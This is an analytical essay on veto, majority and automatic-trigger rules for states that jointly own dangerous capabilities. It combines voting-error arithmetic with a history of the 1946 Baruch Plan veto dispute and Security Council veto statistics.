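# Decision rules for jointly owned dangerous capabilities: veto, majority and automatic triggers

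## What a decision rule for a shared capability has to settle

Some technologies are so dangerous that states have discussed owning them jointly. In 1946 they discussed fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make nuclear weapons possible. More recent proposals concern the chips that train advanced AI systems and spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid. Governments that own such a capability together need a decision rule, which specifies whose agreement, or what event, is enough to use, stop or change it.

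Suppose five states own a system that can destroy an illegal weapons plant anywhere in the world. Each is a joint owner, meaning a state or body with a formal share in the control of a shared capability. They receive a report of such a plant in a sixth country and have to decide whether to strike. The report may be correct, or somebody may have misread a satellite photograph of a fertiliser factory.

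The case is invented, but lawyers have considered a similar one. In *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, Koplow (2016) describes a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons whose parties would create a new body in which no member has a veto. That body could order military action against a state that broke the treaty and would not stop. He compares this to a similar idea for human rights treaties, in which a supermajority of the members, or of an executive council, could authorize force.

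The three kinds of rule for such a body are vetoes, majorities and automatic triggers. A veto lets one named owner block a decision that the others support, and if every owner has one, the rule is unanimity. Majority rules let a large enough group act over the objections of the rest. Unanimity and majority rule are both k-of-n rules, which require at least k of n owners to agree. Among five owners, unanimity is 5 of 5 and a simple majority is 3 of 5. A qualified majority sets the threshold between one half and unanimity, often at two thirds. The blocking minority, the smallest group able to stop a decision, has n − k + 1 members when votes are equal, so one owner can block under 5 of 5 but it takes three under 3 of 5. Weighted voting gives owners different numbers of votes, such as in proportion to what each has invested.

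Under an automatic trigger, the owners agree in advance that a specified event, such as an inspector finding highly enriched uranium, will lead to a specified action. When the event occurs, the action follows without a vote.

States have plenty of experience with these voting rules. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (Forethought, 2026) reports that about 45% of international organisations in the period after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. The author calls it a rough note, so the figures are best read as approximate. Security organisations tend to require unanimity, which makes states more willing to join because they cannot be outvoted, but also slows decisions.

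The UN Security Council combines a qualified majority with vetoes. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter (*Chapter V*) requires nine votes out of fifteen for any non-procedural decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Those members are China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council had eleven members and required seven votes until 31 August 1965, when the changes took effect (*Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*). A permanent member can block a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*.

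### Two errors and five owners

The five states can make two kinds of error. They can bomb the fertiliser factory, using the capability when they should not have (wrongful use), or they can leave a real weapons plant standing (failure to act). Economists who study committees speak of type I and type II errors, but they don't all use the labels the same way. Type I means adopting a bad alternative in Li (2013), but turning down a good project in Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

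Sah and Stiglitz supply the arithmetic. In their model each of n members looks at a proposal and votes yes or no, and the proposal passes if k or more vote yes. Members are fallible, though each is likelier to approve a good proposal than a bad one. If p is the chance that any one member votes yes, and members err independently, the chance that the group acts is

P(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

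where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

Let each of the five owners recognise a real threat with probability 0.8 and believe a false report with probability 0.1. Under 3 of 5, a real threat draws exactly three yes votes with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.205. It draws four with probability 0.410 and all five with probability 0.328. Together these come to 94%. The same sum with p = 0.1 gives 0.9% for a false report. Here are all five thresholds:

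| Owners who must agree | Chance of acting on a real threat | Chance of acting on a false report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful strikes, but the group then misses two in three real plants, even though each owner is right about a real plant four times in five. If any single owner may order the strike, the group hits almost every real plant but also four in ten innocent factories. A state acting alone would hit 80% of real plants and 10% of innocent factories, so a group that requires two or three votes does better on both counts. Among the group's possible thresholds, however, any change that reduces one error increases the other. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, a stricter threshold makes a group less likely to accept any proposal,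 good or bad. The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake does and on how many of the reports are true.

An automatic trigger has error rates too, because the test the owners wrote into it can be wrong. A sensor that catches 80% of real plants and misfires on 10% of false alarms has the same error rates as the lone owner.

Some of the assumptions behind these figures will not hold for real owners, and independence is the most likely to fail. If all five states rely on the same satellite feed and simply believe it, they will all be right or all be wrong. Every row of the table then becomes 80% and 10%, and voting only adds delay.

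Sah and Stiglitz also assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, whereas Li allows for members who have conflicting interests or weigh the two errors differently. Suppose one of the five owners secretly supplies the plant and votes no whatever the evidence. Under unanimity, the group never acts. Under 3 of 5, it needs three votes from the other four, and its chance of acting on a real threat drops from 94% to a tolerable 82%.

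Suppose one owner wants the sixth country bombed regardless and always votes yes. Under 3 of 5, the chance of acting on a false report rises from 0.9% to about 5%. With two such owners it is 27%. With three it is 100%, and the bloc can strike any target it likes. This is capture, in which one owner or bloc controls a shared body and uses it for its own ends. Unanimity protects far better against this, because three such owners would still need the honest votes of the other two, who will both believe a false report only 1% of the time.

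### What happens if the owners do not agree

The table assumes that there is no strike without enough yes votes. The owners could choose a different default outcome, which is what happens if they reach no decision. For example, they could agree that a strike goes ahead 48 hours after any report unless they hold a vote and stop it. This is a reverse vote. If stopping the strike takes all five owners, a single owner who believes the report can make sure it goes ahead. The group then acts on 99.97% of real threats and 41% of false reports, the same as under 1 of 5.

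So "unanimity" can describe either the most cautious rule in the table or the most reckless, depending on the default. In general, if k of n owners must vote to stop an action, it proceeds whenever at least n − k + 1 owners favour it. With five owners, a simple majority is the only threshold that is the same under either default, because 5 − 3 + 1 is 3. Even that holds only if everybody votes, because an absent owner counts as a no when the group must vote to act and as a yes when it must vote to stop.

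The point matters most for actions that continue, such as economic sanctions or an embargo on chips. Under an ordinary veto, one owner can prevent sanctions from starting and, if lifting them takes another vote, can also keep existing sanctions in place. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, attributes two opposite complaints about the Council, that it does too little and that it acts unwisely, partly to this effect of the veto. The veto makes resolutions hard to pass and hard to correct afterwards, and members who expect trouble correcting a resolution are warier of letting it pass.

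Drafters can get around this. A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless its supporters find the votes to renew it. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in 2015 to carry out the nuclear agreement with Iran, went further and reversed the default. It provided for the end of earlier UN sanctions on Iran, but any of the seven states in the agreement could notify the Council that it believed another party was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which could once protect Iran from sanctions, could now be used to restore them.

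Galbraith calls this device a trigger termination and divides it into three parts: who may set it off, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to work. Under Resolution 2231, any single state in the agreement could set it off based on its own belief, and it took thirty days to work. Galbraith thinks such a low threshold was justified in the Iranian case despite its drawbacks, but recommends a higher one for most other uses.

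A decision rule can also handle deadlock by lowering the voting threshold over time. Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites, once required 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share for important decisions, so the United States needed at least some European support. According to Forethought, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after sixty days, which the United States could meet without European votes.

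### Four decisions that may need different rules

The five owners need rules for ordering the strike, stopping the system, changing the rules and punishing one another. There is no reason why a single threshold should suit all four decisions, and organisations often use several. Forethought finds that the strictest rules mostly apply to money, security and amendments. The International Monetary Fund, for example, requires 70% of the weighted vote for investment decisions and 85% for amendments, which the United States alone has enough votes to block.

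The rules interact, however. Suppose any three of the five owners can launch a strike and any one can halt it. If the weapon takes a day to arrive, any owner who opposed the launch has time to cancel it, so a strike effectively requires all five to agree. If the weapon arrives in ten minutes, the owners have little chance to halt it, and the effective rule is 3 of 5. A designer who sets the two thresholds separately may not get the launch and halt rules they intended.

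The other rules, including any veto, are only as secure as the rule for amending them. If three of five owners can rewrite the founding agreement, they can abolish a unanimity requirement and then order a strike without the other two. Article 108 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations (1966) reprinted in its record of the enlargement, requires two thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two thirds of the member states to ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council", so each permanent member can block an amendment that would remove its veto.

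Admitting new owners also changes a rule, even if nobody changes the threshold. If two states join the five and three votes still suffice, the group acts on 2.6% of false reports instead of 0.9%. If the rule is unanimity, two more owners cut the group's chance of acting on a real threat from 33% to 21%. Before the Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen, states had to settle what counted as keeping the rule the same. Sievers and Daws explain in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* that seven votes out of eleven could be read as a 60% standard or as two thirds. The first reading gave nine votes out of fifteen and the second gave ten. France and the Soviet Union at first supported ten, then accepted nine.

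Punishment is the hardest of the four, because the accused may have a vote. If the illegal plant were on the territory of one of the five owners, that owner could block any action against itself under unanimity. The others could exclude it from the vote. If the remaining four judge honestly, requiring all of them to agree would catch a real violation 41% of the time, and requiring only three would catch one 82% of the time. But if all four must agree, a single ally of the accused can still block action. Exclusion also gives owners a motive to accuse a rival just to remove its vote.

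The United Nations Charter only partly prevents states from voting on their own disputes. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain in the Security Council, but only from decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph of Article 52. The International Court of Justice added in 1971 that this duty arises only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and which of its members are parties to it. The heaviest penalties are suspension and expulsion, which Articles 5 and 6 let the General Assembly impose only on the Council's recommendation. A permanent member can veto that recommendation. Suspension also requires that the Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action against the state, which a permanent member could also have vetoed.

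## The 1946 dispute over a veto on atomic punishment

In 1946 twelve governments tried to agree on rules for sharing the atomic industry, from uranium mines to bombs. They met as the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had created that January. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union had been racing to build one since August 1945. The talks failed. One dispute was over whether a great power that broke the agreement could veto its own punishment.

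### A plan that left out punishment

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. Acheson brought in a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. In March *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous atomic activities and leave the safer ones to national governments.

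Acheson explained the preference for ownership that November, in a three-hour talk with John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly. According to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson said that inspectors who go round looking at things cannot tell what a factory is for until the last stages of production, which go so fast that the discovery comes too late. If the authority's international staff run the mines and plants, foreigners are already inside as operators, and inspection is a by-product of their work.

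The consultants assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) quotes a scenario that one of them sketched. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to expel the authority's staff and seize its factory. He needs about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile, the other members get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, so they attack Ruritania with conventional weapons, bombing the factory first.

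The scenario leaves out how the other members would decide to go to war. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had warned the consultants at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one consultant thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on something so political. The omission was therefore deliberate. But if the treaty set no rule for punishment, the Charter's rule would apply, and any of the five permanent members could block action by the Council.

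### What Baruch wanted exempted

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan to the Commission. Baruch thought the plan provided little more than a warning. He estimated the warning time at three months to a year and expected new technology to shorten it. Wu reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions when they met Baruch's team. Lilienthal agreed that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson replied that nobody could have absolute security. Among the military chiefs Baruch consulted, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz supported them. Truman sided with Baruch and approved both the sanctions and a ban on vetoing them.

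On 14 June 1946, at the Commission's first meeting, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority along the consultants' lines. He then added penalties, which the treaty should fix in advance and make as immediate and certain as possible. He listed five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
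- seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

The list of offences runs from dropping an atomic bomb to breaching a permit. Baruch left the negotiating governments to decide how severe the penalty for each should be. He suggested that the United Nations could also punish individuals, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

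The exemption was narrow. Baruch said that he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem", and that no veto should protect states that broke their agreements not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes. The permanent members would keep their vetoes on all other matters.

Bernard Baruch's main argument against a veto was that punishment had to be fast: "The bomb does not wait upon debate. To delay may be to die." He said a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But once the international authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He concluded that the time between violation and response would be too short for extended discussion.

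This argument is weaker than it sounds, because twelve months is a long time for a committee, and Baruch himself presumed that no country would start a war with only one bomb. A deadline would also have dealt with slow debate. The stronger reason for the clause was that the most likely violator held a veto and would use it to block action, however quick the debate. Wu thinks this was probably part of Baruch's motive. American officials strongly believed that violations would come from the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and the Soviet Union had used its veto often in the Council's first months.

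The clause also reversed American policy. When governments were drafting the Charter, American experts had looked for a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let the Council order American forces into military action without American consent. Under Baruch's clause, the United States would have lost that protection for atomic offences. It probably ran little risk in practice, since most of the Council's members were friendly.

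### The Soviet case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament before international control. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported from the Soviet press that Gromyko had proposed an international agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any stocks. A second agreement would later set up a system of international control.

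Gromyko defended the veto by appealing to the Charter. In a speech that July, which Wu quotes, he told the Commission that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. He said the Soviet Union could not accept a proposal that weakened this unanimity at all, on any question of peace and security. On 24 July he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

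Governments had built the United Nations on the assumption that the great powers would act together or not at all. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, thinks the Soviet government read Baruch's clause as a decision to attack the basis of the post-war settlement. Baruch answered that he was leaving the Charter's veto intact and asking only for a special rule on atomic energy. He was legally correct, but atomic weapons were the most important military question of the day, so this was a large exception for the Soviet Union.

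The Soviet delegation could also see that the American proposals had majority support. At the meeting of 19 June, according to the report that Smith passed on, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico announced their approval. With the United States, that made seven of the twelve governments on the Commission. Two weeks later the Commission adopted rules under which it would decide everything by majority.

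The position in the Security Council was much the same, because the Commission consisted of the Council's eleven members plus Canada. Six of the eleven had therefore approved the plan within five days of hearing it, one fewer than the seven needed for a Council decision. Baruch was in effect asking the Soviet Union to give up its power to block a punishment alone and accept a 7-of-11 rule in a body where it expected to lose. Blocking a punishment would then take five members (11 − 7 + 1), and the Soviet Union could probably rely on only two votes, its own and Poland's.

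*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that show how the Soviet position then developed. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the delegation was stuck in "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In the General Assembly on 29 October, Molotov called for general arms reductions and a ban on atomic weapons. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with their own.

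The Americans pointed out that Molotov's proposal contained nothing about international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add a point calling for permanent control and special inspection bodies, within what he called the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that atomic energy and other arms should have separate inspectors, because atomic control would be permanent and control of other arms temporary.

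### Three different vetoes

Stalin's approval of inspection did not settle the argument over the veto, partly because "veto" could mean any of three powers. A permanent member might block the authority's daily work, for example by keeping its staff out of a mine. It might block a finding that somebody had broken the treaty, or accept the finding but block the punishment. A state could reasonably accept majority voting on the first and insist on a veto over the third.

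The American delegation drew some of these distinctions in its third memorandum to the Commission explaining Baruch's speech. The authority alone would make administrative decisions. If a state committed a breach that did not seriously threaten peace, the Security Council could enforce the rules as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. For serious violations, which meant virtually everything on Baruch's list, the Council would choose the response and no permanent member could veto it.

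The two sides moved closer together on the daily work of the control system. On 14 December 1946 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that used most of Molotov's wording. It placed the future control system "within the framework of the Security Council", which could mean that the Council would direct the inspectors, subject to the veto. But it also provided that the control bodies would get their powers from the treaties that created them. By voting for this provision, the Soviet Union accepted that a treaty could give inspectors powers of their own.

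In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed, more specifically, that the control bodies should work under their own rules and decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". So by then the Soviet Union had conceded that its veto need not cover everything inspectors did. How much it had conceded depends on which cases counted as appropriate, and Wu thinks the American side may have missed a chance to find out. Asking would have moved the discussion from the Council's veto to the far less sensitive subject of a control commission's powers.

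Both sides gave less attention to findings of a violation than to punishments, though findings may matter more. Baruch argued that ownership would make violations easy to identify, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would be an unambiguous danger signal. Secret work would be harder to establish. The Commission's scientific discussions suggested that inspectors had almost no chance of detecting the assembly of a bomb itself and would have to watch the nuclear fuel instead. Gromyko's July statement defended unanimity on all questions of peace and security, which could be read to include a finding by the Council, while the 1947 amendment could be read as letting the inspectors reach a finding by majority.

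On punishment, neither government moved at all.

### Acheson's objection, and Baruch's answer

Some American officials also disliked the clause. In late June 1946, Doyle (1946), an assistant to the counselor of the State Department, advised Acheson that the negotiators should stick to the functions of the international authority and that it was "unwise even to branch out to the enforcement problem now".

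Acheson gave Ross the full argument on 2 November. He said people were demanding an automatic sanction against violators, but no such thing existed because the world had no marshal or sheriff to carry it out. Small powers were not the problem, he said, and everybody in the United States had the Soviet Union in mind as the possible violator. If it broke the treaty, governments would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, and there would be war. The same would happen if there were no treaty. Enforcement depended on whether governments would act, and a voting clause could not make them do so. Acheson called talk of enforcement "really paper talk" and said that Baruch, by stressing it, had led the United States into an insoluble problem.

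He compared atomic energy with opium. Governments can control the opium trade because the violators are individuals, whom a state can easily punish, but the violators of atomic controls would be states.

Acheson told Ross that the United States obviously had to set up some system of enforcement but should not rely on it too heavily. He objected to making veto-free punishment a condition of agreement, because the condition made negotiations much harder and would make no difference in a crisis.

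The argument is convincing when the violator is a great power, but less complete when it is a smaller state. If a small country without a protector broke the treaty, the Council could punish it under the ordinary rules, since nobody would veto. If a great power were ready to fight for the offender, the result would again be the war that Acheson described. Baruch's clause could have made a difference when a great power was willing to veto punishment of its ally but not to go to war over it. The clause would have let the rest of the Council act lawfully and forced the protector to choose between fighting and giving way. Acheson did not discuss this case with Ross.

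According to a history that Wu quotes, Baruch considered penalties indispensable, knew they would conflict with the veto, and acknowledged that the final penalty might be war. He thought that if the plan offered only a warning, the American people should know how little it meant. He wanted governments to commit to a response in advance, but Acheson thought they would decide when the time came, whatever they had signed.

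The American delegation's second answer was that no state had to join the treaty. A state that did join would permanently agree that it could not block its own punishment, so the rule respected the principle that great powers are bound only by what they accept. This is a sound legal argument, and contracts work in much the same way. But it was a weak way to persuade the Soviet Union, because a state that expects to be outvoted has good reason not to join.

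By November Baruch's own staff were looking for a way out of the dispute. Acheson told Ross that Herbert Swope, one of Baruch's associates, was sick of the issue and wanted to get away from it. Others hoped to use Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack. The third American memorandum had already suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" to include certain preliminary steps towards an atomic one. States could then respond to the seizure of a plant in self-defence, without waiting for the Council to vote. Baruch's staff wanted to make self-defence an obligation as well as a right. Acheson did not think the idea was very important.

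### Ten votes to none

By late October 1946 Baruch wanted to force a vote in the Commission. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he claimed and said he had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch. Benjamin Cohen, the State Department's counselor, added that even governments that agreed with Baruch might not want to vote against the Russians on such an important issue. Herbert Marks, another official, argued strongly for forcing the vote. They decided to let Baruch have the vote as a way of taking stock, without presenting it as a final break.

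The Commission had resolved to report by 31 December, when several members would leave because their terms on the Security Council were ending. On 5 December the American delegation submitted its findings and recommendations. The Commission accepted the principles behind them on 20 December, and after that the Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft.

The remaining delegates still disagreed about the veto. In the covering letter to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the chairman of its working committee listed the only two passages on which members had failed to agree. Both concerned the veto, and he specifically noted the lack of agreement on the words "by veto or otherwise". Since the Soviet delegate was not participating, the disagreement must have been among the other eleven, who included Poland.

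On 30 December the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

The disputed passages stayed in, with the word "veto" now in quotation marks. Under the first, which Mexico had proposed, the Security Council's unanimity rule would have no relation to the control agency's daily work, and no government could use a veto to obstruct control or inspection. The second dealt with punishment. Once the treaty had defined the crimes and penalties, a wilful violator would have "no legal right, by 'veto' or otherwise" to escape the consequences. The Commission reasoned that penalties would be useless if a state that had voluntarily signed the treaty could cancel them.

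The Commission recommended only that the "judicial or other processes" for making findings should be swift and certain. It also recommended that the agency report serious violations immediately to every state in the treaty, the General Assembly and the Security Council. These reports would have weakened the veto even if the permanent members had kept it, because a violator could not have stopped the news from reaching governments that were free to act alone. The Commission added that a sufficiently grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence.

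The recommendations still left a central gap in Baruch's scheme because they removed a violator's legal protection without specifying who would order the punishment, by what majority, or with whose forces. They also kept a form of unanimity at the start, since the control system would take effect only when the states whose support was necessary for its success had ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union was plainly one of those states, so it could stop the plan by declining to sign and did not need a veto on punishment.

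The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the subject back to the Commission, which produced a second report that September and a third on 7 May 1948. In the third, it admitted that it had reached a stalemate. On 22 June 1948, according to the State Department (1948), the Council voted nine to two for an American resolution on the reports. The two votes against came from Ukraine and the Soviet Union, whose veto defeated the resolution. The Council then voted nine to none to send the three reports to the General Assembly without taking a position on them.

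The Assembly pressed for more talks, which continued until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device of its own.

### How far the veto caused the failure

From the record, the veto appears to have been one of several obstacles in the negotiations, and probably not the largest, although Baruch and Gromyko both treated it as a matter of principle.

On 12 July 1946 the Australian chairman of a Commission subcommittee that had held five informal meetings reported three differences that governments would have to resolve before they could agree on a plan. The differences were whether to ban atomic weapons in a separate treaty or as part of a general system of control, what kind of controls the system needed, and how it would relate to the United Nations. The veto was part of the third, so an agreement on the veto alone would have left the first two open.

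The first disagreement was about which side would have to trust the other. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs and then negotiate controls. The United States wanted working controls before it gave anything up. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. Baruch had promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was operating, but the American delegation never said at what stage this would happen. That July, less than four weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Wu thinks this may have damaged Soviet confidence in American promises.

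The dispute over the order of steps continued after the concession on majority voting. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed an amendment calling for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The Commission's first report had called for their disposal, in which owners would dismantle the bombs and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. The American delegate objected that the fuel was the real danger. The Soviet delegate replied that nobody could discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons. The members could not even agree on what "destruction" meant. This exchange supports Bechhoefer's view that the timing of disarmament was perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two sides.

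The second question, the kind of control, was nearly as hard. Stalin had accepted inspection in November 1946, at least as a negotiating position, but the American plan also called for an international body to manage the dangerous plants on Soviet territory, with foreigners in positions of authority. The Soviet government had long feared foreign intrusion, so it had strong reasons to refuse. The Americans had reasons not to settle for less, since Acheson thought it worthless to inspect or operate only one or two of the three steps of mining, production and use. A Soviet promise never to veto an inspector's visit would not have narrowed the gap between inspection and international management.

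It is also doubtful that Stalin wanted an agreement. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the negotiations, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Either way, they had good reason to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative, because this reduced what the United States could gain politically from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The bomb programme is better evidence than this late recollection, because Gromyko had himself presented the Soviet position and none of the cables Holloway describes contains such an admission by Stalin.

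American willingness is also open to question. Bechhoefer points out that by January 1947 the United States had demobilised so many troops that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left it "naked". He thinks this may explain why the Americans avoided details about when they would give up the bomb, though he does not accuse them of insincerity.

By 1948 the delegates were discussing quotas for atomic production, but they faced the same obstacle as in June 1946. According to the summary in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation said that quotas were useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

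Even without Baruch's clause, a treaty would probably have failed over the order of disarmament, if nothing else. But Acheson was right that the clause damaged the negotiations. In the summer of 1946, French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks towards technical questions, where agreement looked more likely, but the third American memorandum kept attention on the veto. Delegates from all twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, did adopt a technical report in September. It found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, although the Soviet delegate called most of its conclusions hypothetical because so little information was available. Bechhoefer complains that the veto clause let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter, which the United States had helped to write, and spend less time explaining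 which inspections his government would allow.

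## The case for a veto, and the Security Council's record

Gromyko was repeating an argument he had once made alongside the Americans and British. In June 1945, the American, British, Chinese and Soviet governments jointly defended the veto at the San Francisco conference, where fifty states were writing the UN Charter.

The four governments that sponsored the conference brought a voting rule that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had agreed at Yalta that February. Smaller delegations found it hard to interpret. On 3 June, two Australian delegates, Forde and Evatt, reported home that New Zealand had asked the sponsors exactly which decisions a veto could stop (*Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, 1945). Only the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, had replied, giving his personal opinion that a veto could not stop the Council from investigating a dispute. The next day, Forde and Evatt reported that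 the Soviet ambassador had told the other sponsors that Moscow interpreted the Yalta rule as allowing a veto to stop the Council from even discussing a dispute.

The sponsors settled the matter in a joint statement on 7 June, which France later supported and the United Nations reprinted in its record of practice under Article 27. Under the statement, no single member could prevent discussion, but an investigation could be vetoed, despite Cadogan's opinion, because the sponsors thought it could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

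The sponsors' main reason for the veto was that the permanent members would carry most of the burden of keeping the peace. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit organisation Security Council Report, quotes their argument that these members could not be expected to accept that duty "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". The sponsors added that their rule was looser than that of the League of Nations, where every member of the Council could block action. They also pointed out that the five permanent members could not act alone. A decision needed seven of the eleven votes, so any five of the six elected members could block it.

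### What the veto protects

The first argument for a veto is that the state contributing most to a shared capability may not join without one. That state has the most to lose if the others use the capability against it, and it can usually stay out. The United States had stayed out of the League of Nations. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up his copy of the draft UN Charter after telling the veto's critics that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter.

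The League of Nations' history offers some support for the argument that a veto keeps great powers from leaving. League members could normally block a decision, but a state that was party to a dispute lost its vote on the report about it. In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report against Japan's seizure of Manchuria by 42 votes to one. Japan cast the opposing vote, which did not count, and a month later it gave notice that it was leaving. In 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. No permanent member of the Security Council has left the United Nations in eighty years. However, great powers have other reasons to stay, and two departures from the League are a small sample.

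The second argument is that a veto keeps the Council from ordering a war against a permanent member. Without it, nine members of today's Council could order an attack on Russia or the United States over its objection. The other states would then have to fight a nuclear power or admit that they had not meant their vote.

The third argument for a veto is that it protects against capture, since a bloc cannot use the body against a member that has a veto. The Charter gives this protection to each of the five permanent members. The ten elected members have it only as a group. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, so any seven elected members can block it together.

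The sponsors' own reason for the veto has weakened since 1945. They were concerned about being obliged to act, and the Charter's drafters expected members to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal. No state ever signed one. The Council instead authorises volunteers to use force, and a permanent member that dislikes the operation can decline to join. A right to refuse to take part would therefore meet the 1945 objection. It would not help a state that feared an attack on itself or an ally, so today's case for the veto depends mainly on the dangers of war and capture. The veto also covers decisions on matters such as aid deliveries or a panel of inspectors, where neither danger is obviously present.

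### How often the permanent members use it

The usual objection to the veto is that it paralyses the Council. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), on the website of Sievers and Daws's handbook, gives each state's total up to 7 April 2026. The table adds the vetoes cast by Russia and China together on 17 September and by Russia alone on 30 October. Its figures for the later period are minimums.

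| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990–October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All five | 232 | 91 | 323 |

The table leaves out two vetoes from private meetings about the choice of a Secretary-General.

The Security Council had adopted 2,815 resolutions by 30 January 2026, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026). Security Council Report counts 264 drafts and amendments that vetoes had defeated by the end of 2025, or about one for every eleven resolutions adopted. That ratio has fallen sharply over time. By the end of 1989, the Council had adopted 646 resolutions and vetoes had defeated about 190 proposals, or roughly one for every three resolutions. Since then, the Council has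 adopted more than 2,100 resolutions and vetoes have defeated about 70 proposals, or about one for every thirty.

The Security Council has been far busier since the Cold War than during it, although vetoes have been rising again. Permanent members vetoed only ten drafts in the 1990s, but 37 from 2015 to 2024, including 14 on the war in Syria. The seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986.

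Michael Scharf, a legal scholar whose work Security Council Report uses, divides the Cold War into two periods by who used the veto most. Until 1965, most UN members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. Decolonisation then brought in dozens of new members, the majority shifted, and from 1966 to 1989 the United States vetoed far more than the Soviet Union. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has used most of its later ones to block decisions that it thought would harm Israel. France, Britain and the United States together vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

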